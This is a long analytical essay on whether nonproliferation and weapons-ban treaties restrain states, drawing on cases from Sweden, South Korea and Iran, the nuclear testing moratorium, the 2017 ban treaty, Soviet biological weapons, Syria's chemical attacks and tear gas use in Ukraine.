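In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes three models. In the security model, states build the bomb when a rival threatens them, and hold back when none does or when an ally protects them. In the domestic politics model, the outcome depends on scientists, officers and politicians who stand to gain or lose from a weapons programme. In the norms model, leaders care what the bomb symbolises. Sagan contrasts France, which tested a bomb in 1960 partly to show it was still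 a great power, with Ukraine, which gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. By the 1990s, he argues, the NPT had made states that built new nuclear arsenals look like outlaws.

Ukraine is a fair test of the NPT's influence because it did not join until 1994. Drawing on his own research, Potter (2010) reports in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that the treaty was only a secondary influence in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukrainian leaders were most afraid of economic collapse and of losing Crimea, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. They also knew they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the weapons. Kazakhstan's leaders were in no hurry to give up their weapons and thought they might be useful for bargaining. Moral objections seem to have mattered much only in Belarus, where they came from the convictions of its leader, Stanislav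 Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist.

Maria Rost Rublee makes a stronger case for norms in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which covers Japan, Sweden and Egypt, among others. She distinguishes leaders who came to agree with the norm from those who conformed to avoid standing out and those who wanted to resemble countries they admired. Each of the three countries was a non-party between signing the NPT and ratifying it, Sweden for over a year, Japan for six years and Egypt for more than twelve. Rublee argues that the treaty changed how Japanese and Egyptian elites valued nuclear weapons. It also gave officials budgets and careers that depended on nonproliferation, which made the policy harder to reverse.

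Etel Solingen studied many of the same countries and disagrees. She argues that governments that want foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because a programme would endanger both. By Potter's summary, she found that most of the nine states she examined chose restraint before deciding to ratify the NPT. Egypt fits either account. It held back from building a bomb for years without ratifying, although its neighbour Israel had one, and then ratified in 1981 when it wanted to buy Western reactors. Its public records don't show clearly whether its leaders had come to see the bomb as illegitimate or as too expensive.

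Protection by an ally is another common explanation for nuclear restraint, especially Japan's. Solingen doubts it because Japan's interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with the reliability of the American promise to defend it. She adds that American and Soviet commitments did not stop Israel, Pakistan, Iraq or North Korea from seeking the bomb. Potter considers this evidence suggestive but inconclusive. The commitments were also far from equal. The United States stationed troops in Japan and promised by treaty to defend it, but never made a commitment on that scale to Pakistan.

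Nicholas Miller, in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), puts more weight on American threats. He argues that the record of sanctions leaves out the governments they deterred. After Congress passed laws in the 1970s that made sanctions more likely, governments that depended on the United States had good reason not to start a programme. The governments that went ahead tended to have little to lose, so the United States mostly imposed sanctions where they were least likely to work. Because of this selection problem, sanctions seem to have a poor record, with countries such as Pakistan and North Korea building weapons in spite of them.

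A simpler explanation, from Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), is that few leaders have ever wanted the bomb. Hymans expects a determined effort only from leaders who both fear a rival and take great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. He identifies these leaders from their speeches. Argentina's rulers were proud of their nuclear industry and resented the NPT, but Hymans argues that they did not fear Brazil in the way that drives a leader to build weapons. If so, there was little desire for the bomb in Argentina to restrain. This explanation fits the small number of nuclear states well, but it rests on few cases, and leaders may hide both fear and ambition in public.

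Studies of many countries don't settle the dispute. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose work Potter describes, found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They attribute this partly to a 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for a nonproliferation agreement, so some of the credit would go to a norm older than the NPT. But dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and most could not have afforded a weapons programme. If 10 states out of 100 have programmes and 50 new states appear without one, the share falls from 10% to under 7%, even though no state has ended its programme.

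Other statistical studies suggest the treaty plays a small role. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison found a large gap between members and non-members, but Potter cites earlier research by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke in which members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons. Jo and Gartzke thought the treaty offset its restraining effect by helping to spread nuclear technology. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found that states joined sooner when they faced few threats or would have struggled to build a bomb, which is what selection would produce.

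### Sweden and South Korea

Sweden is a good case for the norm because it had the means to build a bomb and no formal ally to stop it. Its supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in 1954, and in 1957 American intelligence estimated that Sweden would probably produce its first in about 1961. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. In 1958 the government refused to fund weapons design, but it allowed research on protection against nuclear attack, some of which could also have helped to build a weapon.

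For the next decade Sweden kept open the option of building a bomb while becoming a leading advocate of disarmament. In 1961 its foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed that countries without nuclear weapons form a club and promise not to acquire them. Swedish diplomats then helped to negotiate the NPT and pushed for it to require disarmament measures too. The armed forces had dropped their demand for a bomb by the time Sweden signed the treaty in 1968. Sweden ratified it in 1970.

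Cost and American influence also discouraged Sweden from building a bomb. The United States sold Sweden cheap enriched uranium on condition that it was used peacefully, which made a domestic fuel supply less attractive. The navy and air force worried that a bomb would take money from ships and aircraft. Some officers also expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked, despite Sweden's neutrality.

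The decisive evidence on why Sweden did not build the bomb is in the Social Democrats' internal papers, Prime Minister Tage Erlander's diaries and the armed services' budget plans. Most importantly, these show that the party's opponents of the bomb organised in the mid-1950s, while the military leadership still wanted it, and that the services' doubts about its cost grew later. Had those doubts come first, the moral arguments could have been a respectable way to present a financial decision. The sequence favours the norm against nuclear weapons as an explanation, but it also means that the norm influenced Sweden about a decade before the NPT existed. The treaty's contribution was to turn a decision that Sweden had repeatedly postponed into a commitment not to build the bomb.

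South Korea, by contrast, changed its policy under pressure. The United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but had not ratified it. It tried to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France and a reactor from Canada. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada would not go ahead with the reactor sale until South Korea joined the treaty, and South Korea ratified it in April 1975.

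The programme continued after ratification. Park's government kept trying to buy the French plant, and in June 1975 Park said publicly that South Korea would develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. That December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned the government that the purchase would endanger its whole relationship with the United States. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and for help in financing reactors. It gave up the purchase in January 1976.

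Declassified American cables record the threats and what followed within weeks, which is strong evidence for Miller's explanation. They are also hard to reconcile with Solingen's claim that South Korea had chosen restraint before it ratified. The cables can't show how Park weighed the threats in private. His papers might show that he already doubted the programme, or that he meant to resume it later. Some covert work did continue after 1976.

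The NPT caused little of this pressure. The United States pressed Israel to accept visits to its reactor in the early 1960s, before the treaty existed, so it would probably have threatened South Korea without the treaty too. The treaty did give Canada a ready-made condition for its sale, but Park's government met that condition and kept pursuing the bomb. The main evidence of South Korean restraint therefore dates from the American threats onward.

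### Iran and the members that break the treaty

Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran pursued nuclear weapons or related work after joining the NPT. Philipp Bleek, in a study that Potter cites, found that members were as likely as non-members to start a weapons programme but less likely to complete one. Inspections could explain the difference, because a government that has to hide its work builds more slowly and on a smaller scale. Sanctions and air strikes, which also helped to stop Iraq, could explain it too.

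Iran is still a party to the NPT, but a non-compliant one. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September and declared that agreement void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

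A second war began on 28 February 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that a bomb needs. The agency no longer knows what has happened to that uranium. It can't rule out that Iran has diverted it to weapons, but it has not concluded that Iran did so.

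Iranian legislators have proposed leaving the treaty, though UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* relays a report that the government's official policy against building nuclear weapons had not changed. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, a senior legislator, said in late November parliament would act quickly once the country's leadership decided to withdraw. Iran also told the IAEA that it intended to resume inspections in full, but not while under threat of attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

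Iran has stayed in the NPT for more than a year after the attacks while refusing most of the inspections that give membership its value. Its leaders may think that withdrawal would lose them diplomatic support, or that it would invite another attack. Only the first reason would be evidence that the treaty's standing still matters to them. Other governments may conclude that nuclear weapons protect a state better than membership does. Iran was a member when two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, bombed facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. North Korea, which has left the treaty and has nuclear weapons, has not been bombed.

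Iran was also the main obstacle at the NPT's review conference in New York, which ended without agreement on 22 May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, after 2015 and 2022. The final draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping language about Iran, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a condemnation of the attacks.

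Members still expressed general support for the treaty, and the failure of the UN talks doesn't mean they stopped complying. But it weakens their ability to condemn anyone. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that negotiators had also removed expressions of concern about North Korea's weapons. If members can't agree to criticise the only state that left the treaty and built a bomb, a government considering the same course has less reason to fear disapproval.

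### Why most nuclear testing stopped

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, yet the ban does not legally bind any of those countries.

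Nuclear testing is a useful case because compliance with a treaty in force can't explain the restraint. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT carried out about 2,000 tests before 1997. Since India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

The halt in nuclear testing began before formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France and China tested until 1996 and stopped a few months before they signed. The approaching treaty probably determined when they stopped, but both had used the remaining time to finish their planned tests, so they gave up less by stopping.

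The treaty may also have pushed India towards testing. Indian scientists and politicians who wanted a test could argue that the country had to act before international pressure made testing impossible. India prepared to test in 1995, while negotiations were under way, but held back after the United States noticed. It tested in 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. India's newly elected nationalist government already favoured nuclear weapons, so the treaty may have affected the timing of the tests more than the decision to carry them out.

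Technology explains much of the American restraint on testing. US laboratories check their warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and they have records from more than 1,000 tests. The United States has learned more from testing than any rival, so it benefits if nobody tests, and it would have had reason to stop even without a norm against testing.

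Technology explains the halt in testing less well for countries that have conducted few tests. China has conducted about 45, and India and Pakistan only a handful each. A scientist involved in India's 1998 tests later said that its hydrogen bomb had not worked as intended. If technology were the whole reason, India should have been among the first to test again, but it has not tested in 28 years.

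India has a more concrete reason not to test. In 2005 it promised to continue its moratorium as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States, and another test would put its access to foreign reactors and fuel at risk. This material risk is hard to separate from the norm against testing. Suppliers could have demanded something else, but they probably chose a halt to testing because almost every government already considered testing unacceptable, and the test-ban treaty had helped to establish that view.

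Mutual deterrence is a third explanation. A country that tests gives its rivals a reason to test too, and those with the least testing experience would learn the most. In a November 2026 interview, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the IAEA, urged nuclear-armed states to keep to their voluntary moratoria and said that Russia should respond proportionately if any of them tested (summarised in Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*).

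These explanations predict different reactions to a new test. If mutual deterrence sustains the moratorium, an American test should soon lead to Russian and Chinese ones. If the norm matters independently, some governments that would benefit from testing would still refrain. North Korea's tests provide little evidence for either explanation. They did not start a wider round of testing, but they also gave the United States and Russia no military reason to test.

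The treaty also makes secret tests harder to hide, an effect that does not depend on stigma. While waiting for it to enter into force, its members began building a worldwide monitoring network, with more than 300 planned stations to detect shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces. The United States already had its own detection system, but the network gives other governments evidence that does not come from Washington. A state that wants to cheat must now keep its explosions very small or go to great lengths to hide them, and it generally learns less from small tests.

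### Testing since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said this matched the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified, and his government promised not to test unless the United States did. Russia has apparently kept that promise for three years, which suggests that ratification was not what had stopped it from testing. However, the treaty is not in force, so ratifying it had added little to Russia's obligations.

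In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He claimed that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing, according to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump did not publish evidence for his claim about the other countries. If it were true, the norm against testing would already be much weaker than the public record suggests.

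A year later the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a "decoupled" nuclear test. In such a test, the bomb goes off inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing in this way.

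A secret Chinese test would violate the norm, but China would presumably test in secret only if it expected worse consequences from testing openly, because digging a large cavity to hide the test is expensive and hiding it also limits its size. Those consequences could be diplomatic condemnation, which would be an effect of the norm, or an American decision to test in return, which would not.

As of mid-November 2026, no state is publicly known to have conducted a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017, but Ulyanov said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. The moratorium has outlasted Russia's withdrawal and an American president's announcement that he would end it, although neither government has yet said it needs an explosive test for a particular weapon.

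### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest nuclear equivalent to the landmine ban. Governments adopted it in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. It bans members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members also may not let others deploy nuclear weapons on their territory or help anyone with a banned activity. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so any effect on existing arsenals would have to be indirect.

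There is little sign that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has restrained the states that have them. The worldwide number of warheads fell from about 64,000 at its Cold War peak to about 12,000, but nearly all of that reduction came before 2017. Since then, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired without a replacement. At the opening of the ban's first review conference, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in military doctrine and that some arsenals were growing (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

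Membership has also grown slowly. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) counts 75 parties and another 26 signatories, up from 73 parties in February 2025. Few of these countries were likely to build nuclear weapons, and those that belong to the NPT as non-nuclear states had already promised not to.

The treaty has had a clearer influence on some investors. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. One criterion in its new policy was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate the product, and the 2017 ban met it. The Netherlands has not joined the ban, so the treaty indirectly affected a firm in a state outside it. However, Norway's state investment fund had begun excluding nuclear weapons producers more than a decade earlier, so some investors did not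 need the ban to take this step.

Such decisions probably have little effect on the weapons themselves. Companies that build missiles and submarines sell to governments under contracts that can run for decades. If a pension fund sells its shares, another investor can buy them, and the company's orders stay the same. Divestment would matter more if so many banks refused to lend that producers had to pay higher interest, but even then a government could cover the difference. A cluster munitions maker with few orders is much easier to discourage.

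America's allies are a harder test, because they would have to give up something they value to join the ban. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are widely understood to host American nuclear bombs, which they would have to send back. The Dutch parliament pushed its government to take part in the 2017 negotiations, but the Netherlands then cast the only vote against the treaty. Germany and Norway attended the first two meetings of the ban's members as observers, in 2022 and 2023, but stayed away from the third in March 2025. The treaty gave domestic critics of nuclear weapons a reason to demand attendance, but those governments gave more weight to NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine.

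Survey experiments suggest that the public in some of these countries supports the ban treaty more than its government does. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed a representative sample of 1,333 people in Japan in 2019. About 75% wanted Japan to join, 17.7% were opposed and the rest were undecided. The researchers also randomly assigned some respondents to read arguments against joining or to learn that others opposed it. Neither turned the public against the treaty.

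In 2022, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons published a similar experiment with about 1,200 Americans. Most respondents who read no criticism supported the treaty, but criticism from officials and information about who opposed the treaty both reduced support. The difference between Japanese and American responses is plausible, because Japanese people have heard about Hiroshima and Nagasaki all their lives, whereas many Americans had probably never thought about the treaty and had weaker opinions.

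These results show how well support survives criticism, but not whether the treaty created it. Opposition to nuclear weapons was strong in Japan long before 2017, so we can't credit the 75% to the ban without comparable surveys from earlier years. A Dutch survey by Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) found that support for joining depended heavily on whether allies or nuclear-armed states would join too. People who want their country to join only if others do put little pressure on their government to go first, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands has joined.

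## What a ban does to states that break it

Almost every state has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, so a government that builds or uses these weapons is usually breaking its own promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly as many. The history of these treaties shows how states react when they are caught or suspected of breaking a ban, and whether the ban still reduces the harm they do.

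### Four responses to an accusation

A government under suspicion can hide what it is doing, deny it, claim that an exception covers it, or defy the rule openly. Many governments combine these responses.

A government may hide a weapon because it fears stigma, but it may also fear sanctions, an air strike or a rival's decision to build the same weapon. Armies keep lawful weapons secret too, so hiding a banned weapon is evidence of a norm only if the government hides it more carefully than its lawful weapons. Hiding can reduce or increase harm, because a hidden programme may be smaller but also more dangerous.

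A government that denies using a weapon would rather not be known for using it, but it may not use the weapon any less. Wanting to be able to deny an attack may affect which weapon it chooses, since one with civilian uses or no markings is easier to disown. That choice reduces harm if the deniable weapon is less deadly. But a government that denies a gas attack also has a reason to keep doctors and inspectors away from the victims.

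A government that claims an exception admits the act and accepts that it needs a justification, as Ukraine did when it claimed to suspend the mine ban. Exceptions can limit harm if they are narrow. In 1975, the year it ratified an older treaty against gas warfare, the United States renounced the first use of tear gas in war except when used defensively to save lives, such as in rescuing aircrew. Driving enemy soldiers out of a trench so that artillery can hit them would not qualify. The limit works only if somebody holds the government to it, and other governments can copy and widen the exception.

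Open defiance is the worst sign for a norm, because the government rejects the rule and accepts how other states will react. North Korea announces its nuclear tests and has written its nuclear status into its constitution, but it left the Nonproliferation Treaty first. Most weapons treaties let members withdraw, so a government that wants to defy a ban can usually leave instead, as Finland and Poland did with landmines. Open defiance by members would therefore be rare even if the norm were weak. A defiant state has little reason to keep its programme small, but its rivals at least know about the programme.

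### Does an excuse confirm the rule?

Lawyers often treat a state's excuses for breaking a norm as evidence that states still accept it. They usually cite paragraph 186 of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes arising under multilateral treaties such as the UN Charter, so the Court had to decide whether customary law separately prohibited force and intervention. States had broken both prohibitions many times, which seemed to be evidence that neither was customary law.

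The Court answered that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, if they treat departures from it as breaches and not as signs of a new rule. It added that a state confirms a rule when it acts against it but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, whether or not the exception applies. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbours from Nicaragua, and collective self-defence is an exception to the ban on force. The Court rejected that defence but noted that the United States had not claimed any new legal right to intervene.

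The Court's reasoning is sound for the cases it was discussing, in which a state appeals to an exception within a rule. A man accused of burglary who says that the owner gave him a key isn't claiming that burglary is allowed. But the reasoning doesn't extend easily to every denial or excuse.

Another objection is that excuses are easy to make. A government that didn't care about the rule would still offer one if it might reduce the penalty. And if states confirm a norm both by obeying it and by breaking it with an excuse, hardly anything could count as evidence against it. In the judgment, for example, the Court considered other reasons American officials had given for intervening in countries' affairs, including those countries' ideology and level of armaments, but set them aside as statements of policy rather than claims about the law.

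A government's denial that it violated a norm is only weak evidence that the norm restrains it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose governments deny violations 95% of the time when a norm restrains what they do, and 90% of the time when it affects only what they say. Someone who thought both situations equally likely should respond to a denial by raising the probability of restraint from 50% to about 51%. Giving up a useful weapon to keep an excuse consistent would be stronger evidence if governments did so 60% of the time under a norm that restrains them and 20% of the time under one that doesn't. It would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

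The Court's own reasoning helps to answer the objection. It held that statements recognising a rule are not enough unless practice confirms them, and that a new right or unprecedented exception might change the rule if other states shared it in principle. A norm can therefore fail. For the norm against chemical weapons, the following observations would count against it:

- A government openly claims a right to use gas in battle, and other governments accept the claim or make it themselves.
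- Governments learn of a confirmed attack and neither object nor change how they deal with the attacker.
- A violator repeatedly exceeds the limits of its own excuse and stops concealing its attacks even where concealment is cheap.
- Armies that had refrained from using gas begin to use it.

Paragraph 186 also concerns whether a legal rule exists, not how much harm it prevents. A rule can remain law even as violations increase, so an estimate of a treaty's benefits shouldn't count a violator's excuses as evidence of restraint.

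### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, and it broke the treaty on a larger scale than any other state is known to have. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Shortly after signing it, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but did much of the country's biological weapons research.

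Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By his account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime. Some of his figures are hard to check, but other defectors and later visits by Western inspectors confirmed that the programme was very large.

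The Soviet government's concealment therefore did not show restraint. The treaty led it to use civilian cover and false explanations, but affected the programme's size much less than its appearance. The treaty probably didn't cause the expansion either, because Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that new genetic techniques were too important to neglect. But the lack of inspections let suspicion persist on both sides. Alibek believed that the United States was also cheating until he toured its former weapons sites in 1991.

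The Soviet Union is not known to have used biological weapons in war after 1972. The norm against them may be one reason, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and an infectious disease could have spread to its own troops.

### Syria: stigma and the threat of force

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 1,400. A year earlier, a Syrian spokesman had said that the country would use such weapons only against an outside attacker, never against its own people. The norm against chemical weapons seems to have influenced that statement, but it didn't prevent the attack, which the government denied carrying out.

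The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention on 14 September. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* says that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and that all the declared stocks removed in 2014 were later destroyed.

Stigma can't explain that timing. Syria had stayed outside the convention for the 16 years it had been in force, then joined within weeks of a serious military threat. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria in recent weeks* (2026) also attributes the decision to the threat of air strikes.

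Stigma does help explain why the United States threatened air strikes. By mid-2013 the war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and President Obama had not threatened to bomb Syria over those deaths. His 2012 warning singled out chemical weapons. Much of the stigma is older than the convention, since many governments renounced gas warfare in 1925. The convention itself contributed inspectors and rules for destroying stockpiles, so the United States and Russia could agree on a plan within days. Air strikes alone might have left most of the stockpile in place.

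The threat of force then faded and the attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, later found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine. By January 2026 its investigators had attributed six attacks to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State group. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, eight years after Syria joined.

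*Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend, counted 336 chemical attacks during Syria's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. Around 90% came after the Ghouta attack, but none of these killed nearly as many people. Most involved chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin and which Syria could lawfully keep for purposes such as treating water.

Syria may have preferred chlorine because it made attacks easier to deny, but a simpler explanation is that Syria had given up most of its declared nerve agent ingredients. Fear of air strikes could also have led it to prefer chlorine. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck other sites in 2018, each time soon after a chemical attack had killed dozens of people. Many smaller attacks brought no military response, so Syria had a reason to keep each attack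 small, whatever it thought of the norm.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* reports that the OPCW made its third such finding in June 2025 and again blamed neither side.

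*Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026), published in November 2026, describes an investigation that Ukraine led with the OPCW's help. The investigation concluded, partly from a video on a pro-Russian channel on the messaging service Telegram, that a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. It was the first investigation to connect the gas to the Russian military, but Ukraine, which led it, is a party to the war. The OPCW had a narrower role. Its designated laboratories confirmed that the samples contained CS, a type of tear gas.

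Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin, a choking agent, in January and April 2026. The article offers no independent confirmation.

The diplomatic response suggests the norm survives. Russia has not claimed a right to use tear gas in battle. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that on 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. But those 34 are fewer than a fifth of the convention's members. The others' silence gives Russia less to fear, though it doesn't mean they accept the practice.

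The military record looks worse. Ukraine had counted just over 4,600 Russian gas attacks by November 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. The count now exceeds 14,000. If both figures are right, the average rose from about 140 attacks a month to nearly 400, despite American, British and European sanctions and three OPCW findings. Better reporting could account for part of the rise, and the counts are uncertain. In one month of 2024, Ukraine recorded 323 attacks but could identify the gas in only 15.

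Tear gas also does more harm in a trench than at a protest, because it is meant to drive soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. Ukraine says its soldiers needed medical care after about 3,000 of the attacks, but a count of gas injuries would leave out soldiers killed this way. Neither side is publicly confirmed to have used nerve agents, perhaps because the norm is stronger for deadlier chemicals, or because conventional weapons work well enough.

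The EU argues that the norm against chemical weapons could lose credibility unless the OPCW formally identifies who is responsible, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*. Syria's case suggests that this might not be enough. OPCW investigators identified the Syrian air force as responsible years after the attacks, and Syria lost only some of its membership rights.

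### What secrecy limits and what it hides

If a ban leads a state to hide its weapons programme, secrecy can make the programme smaller. Its managers can't recruit openly, and each new employee might refuse to cooperate or tell a foreign government, as the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected to Britain in 1989. They have to test where outsiders can't watch. Troops can't train openly with the weapon, and an arsenal that nobody knows about can't deter an enemy. These limits matter less to a large, closed state. The Soviet Union had secret cities, an island for outdoor tests and enough control over its scientists to run a huge programme.

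Secrecy also removes outside safety checks. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and at first doctors did not know what they were treating. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. An open programme could also have had a leak, but foreign experts could have criticised its precautions beforehand and helped afterwards.

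A secret arsenal can also outlast the government that built it. In 2013 Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit places that had been closed to them. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that remaining stocks could fall into the wrong hands. The OPCW has raised 26 questions about Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 remain open.

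Whether secrecy reduces harm overall depends on whether most of the harm comes from accidents or deliberate use. Suppose that secrecy halves the size of a programme but triples the accident risk per unit of size, and that deliberate use falls in proportion to size. The table shows the expected harm for two hypothetical weapons, with an open programme set at 100.

| Weapon | Open programme | Secret programme |
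|---|---|---|
| Mostly dangerous when used | 80 from use + 20 from accidents = 100 | 40 from use + 30 from accidents = 70 |
| Mostly dangerous in accidents | 40 from use + 60 from accidents = 100 | 20 from use + 90 from accidents = 110 |

Sarin is probably closer to the first row, because a leak stays local. Smallpox is closer to the second, because a single infected worker could start an epidemic. A ban that made both programmes secret without ending them could therefore help with sarin and do harm with smallpox.

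Research on human rights offers some evidence that scrutiny encourages concealment. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments take turns answering other governments' criticism of their human rights records. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the fact that the UN set most review dates by lottery. Because chance largely decided which countries were under review in a given year, differences between them and the rest are more likely to be effects of the review than of selection.

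Between 2008 and 2020, a government had an 18.2% chance of starting to prosecute its own officials for abuses in a year when it was under review, compared with 13.5% in other years. Its chance of creating a truth commission, which investigates past abuses publicly, was 0.21% in a review year, down from 1.55% in other years. Schmidt infers that governments under review make visible reforms but avoid producing new evidence against themselves.

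The drop in truth commissions rests on 28 cases in years without a review and one in a review year, so it could be partly due to chance. Governments may also simply have done what their critics asked for, since reviewers mentioned impunity 503 times in the first two rounds but truth commissions only six times.

### When condemnation backfires

Backlash occurs when people become more attached to a practice because outsiders condemn it, and it can lead to what Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatisation. In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) explains how backlash can develop. People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they may take foreign criticism of their country as contempt for themselves. Political and religious leaders can then present the criticism as a threat and win support by resisting it. If they build a movement or a law around that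 resistance, the practice becomes harder to end.

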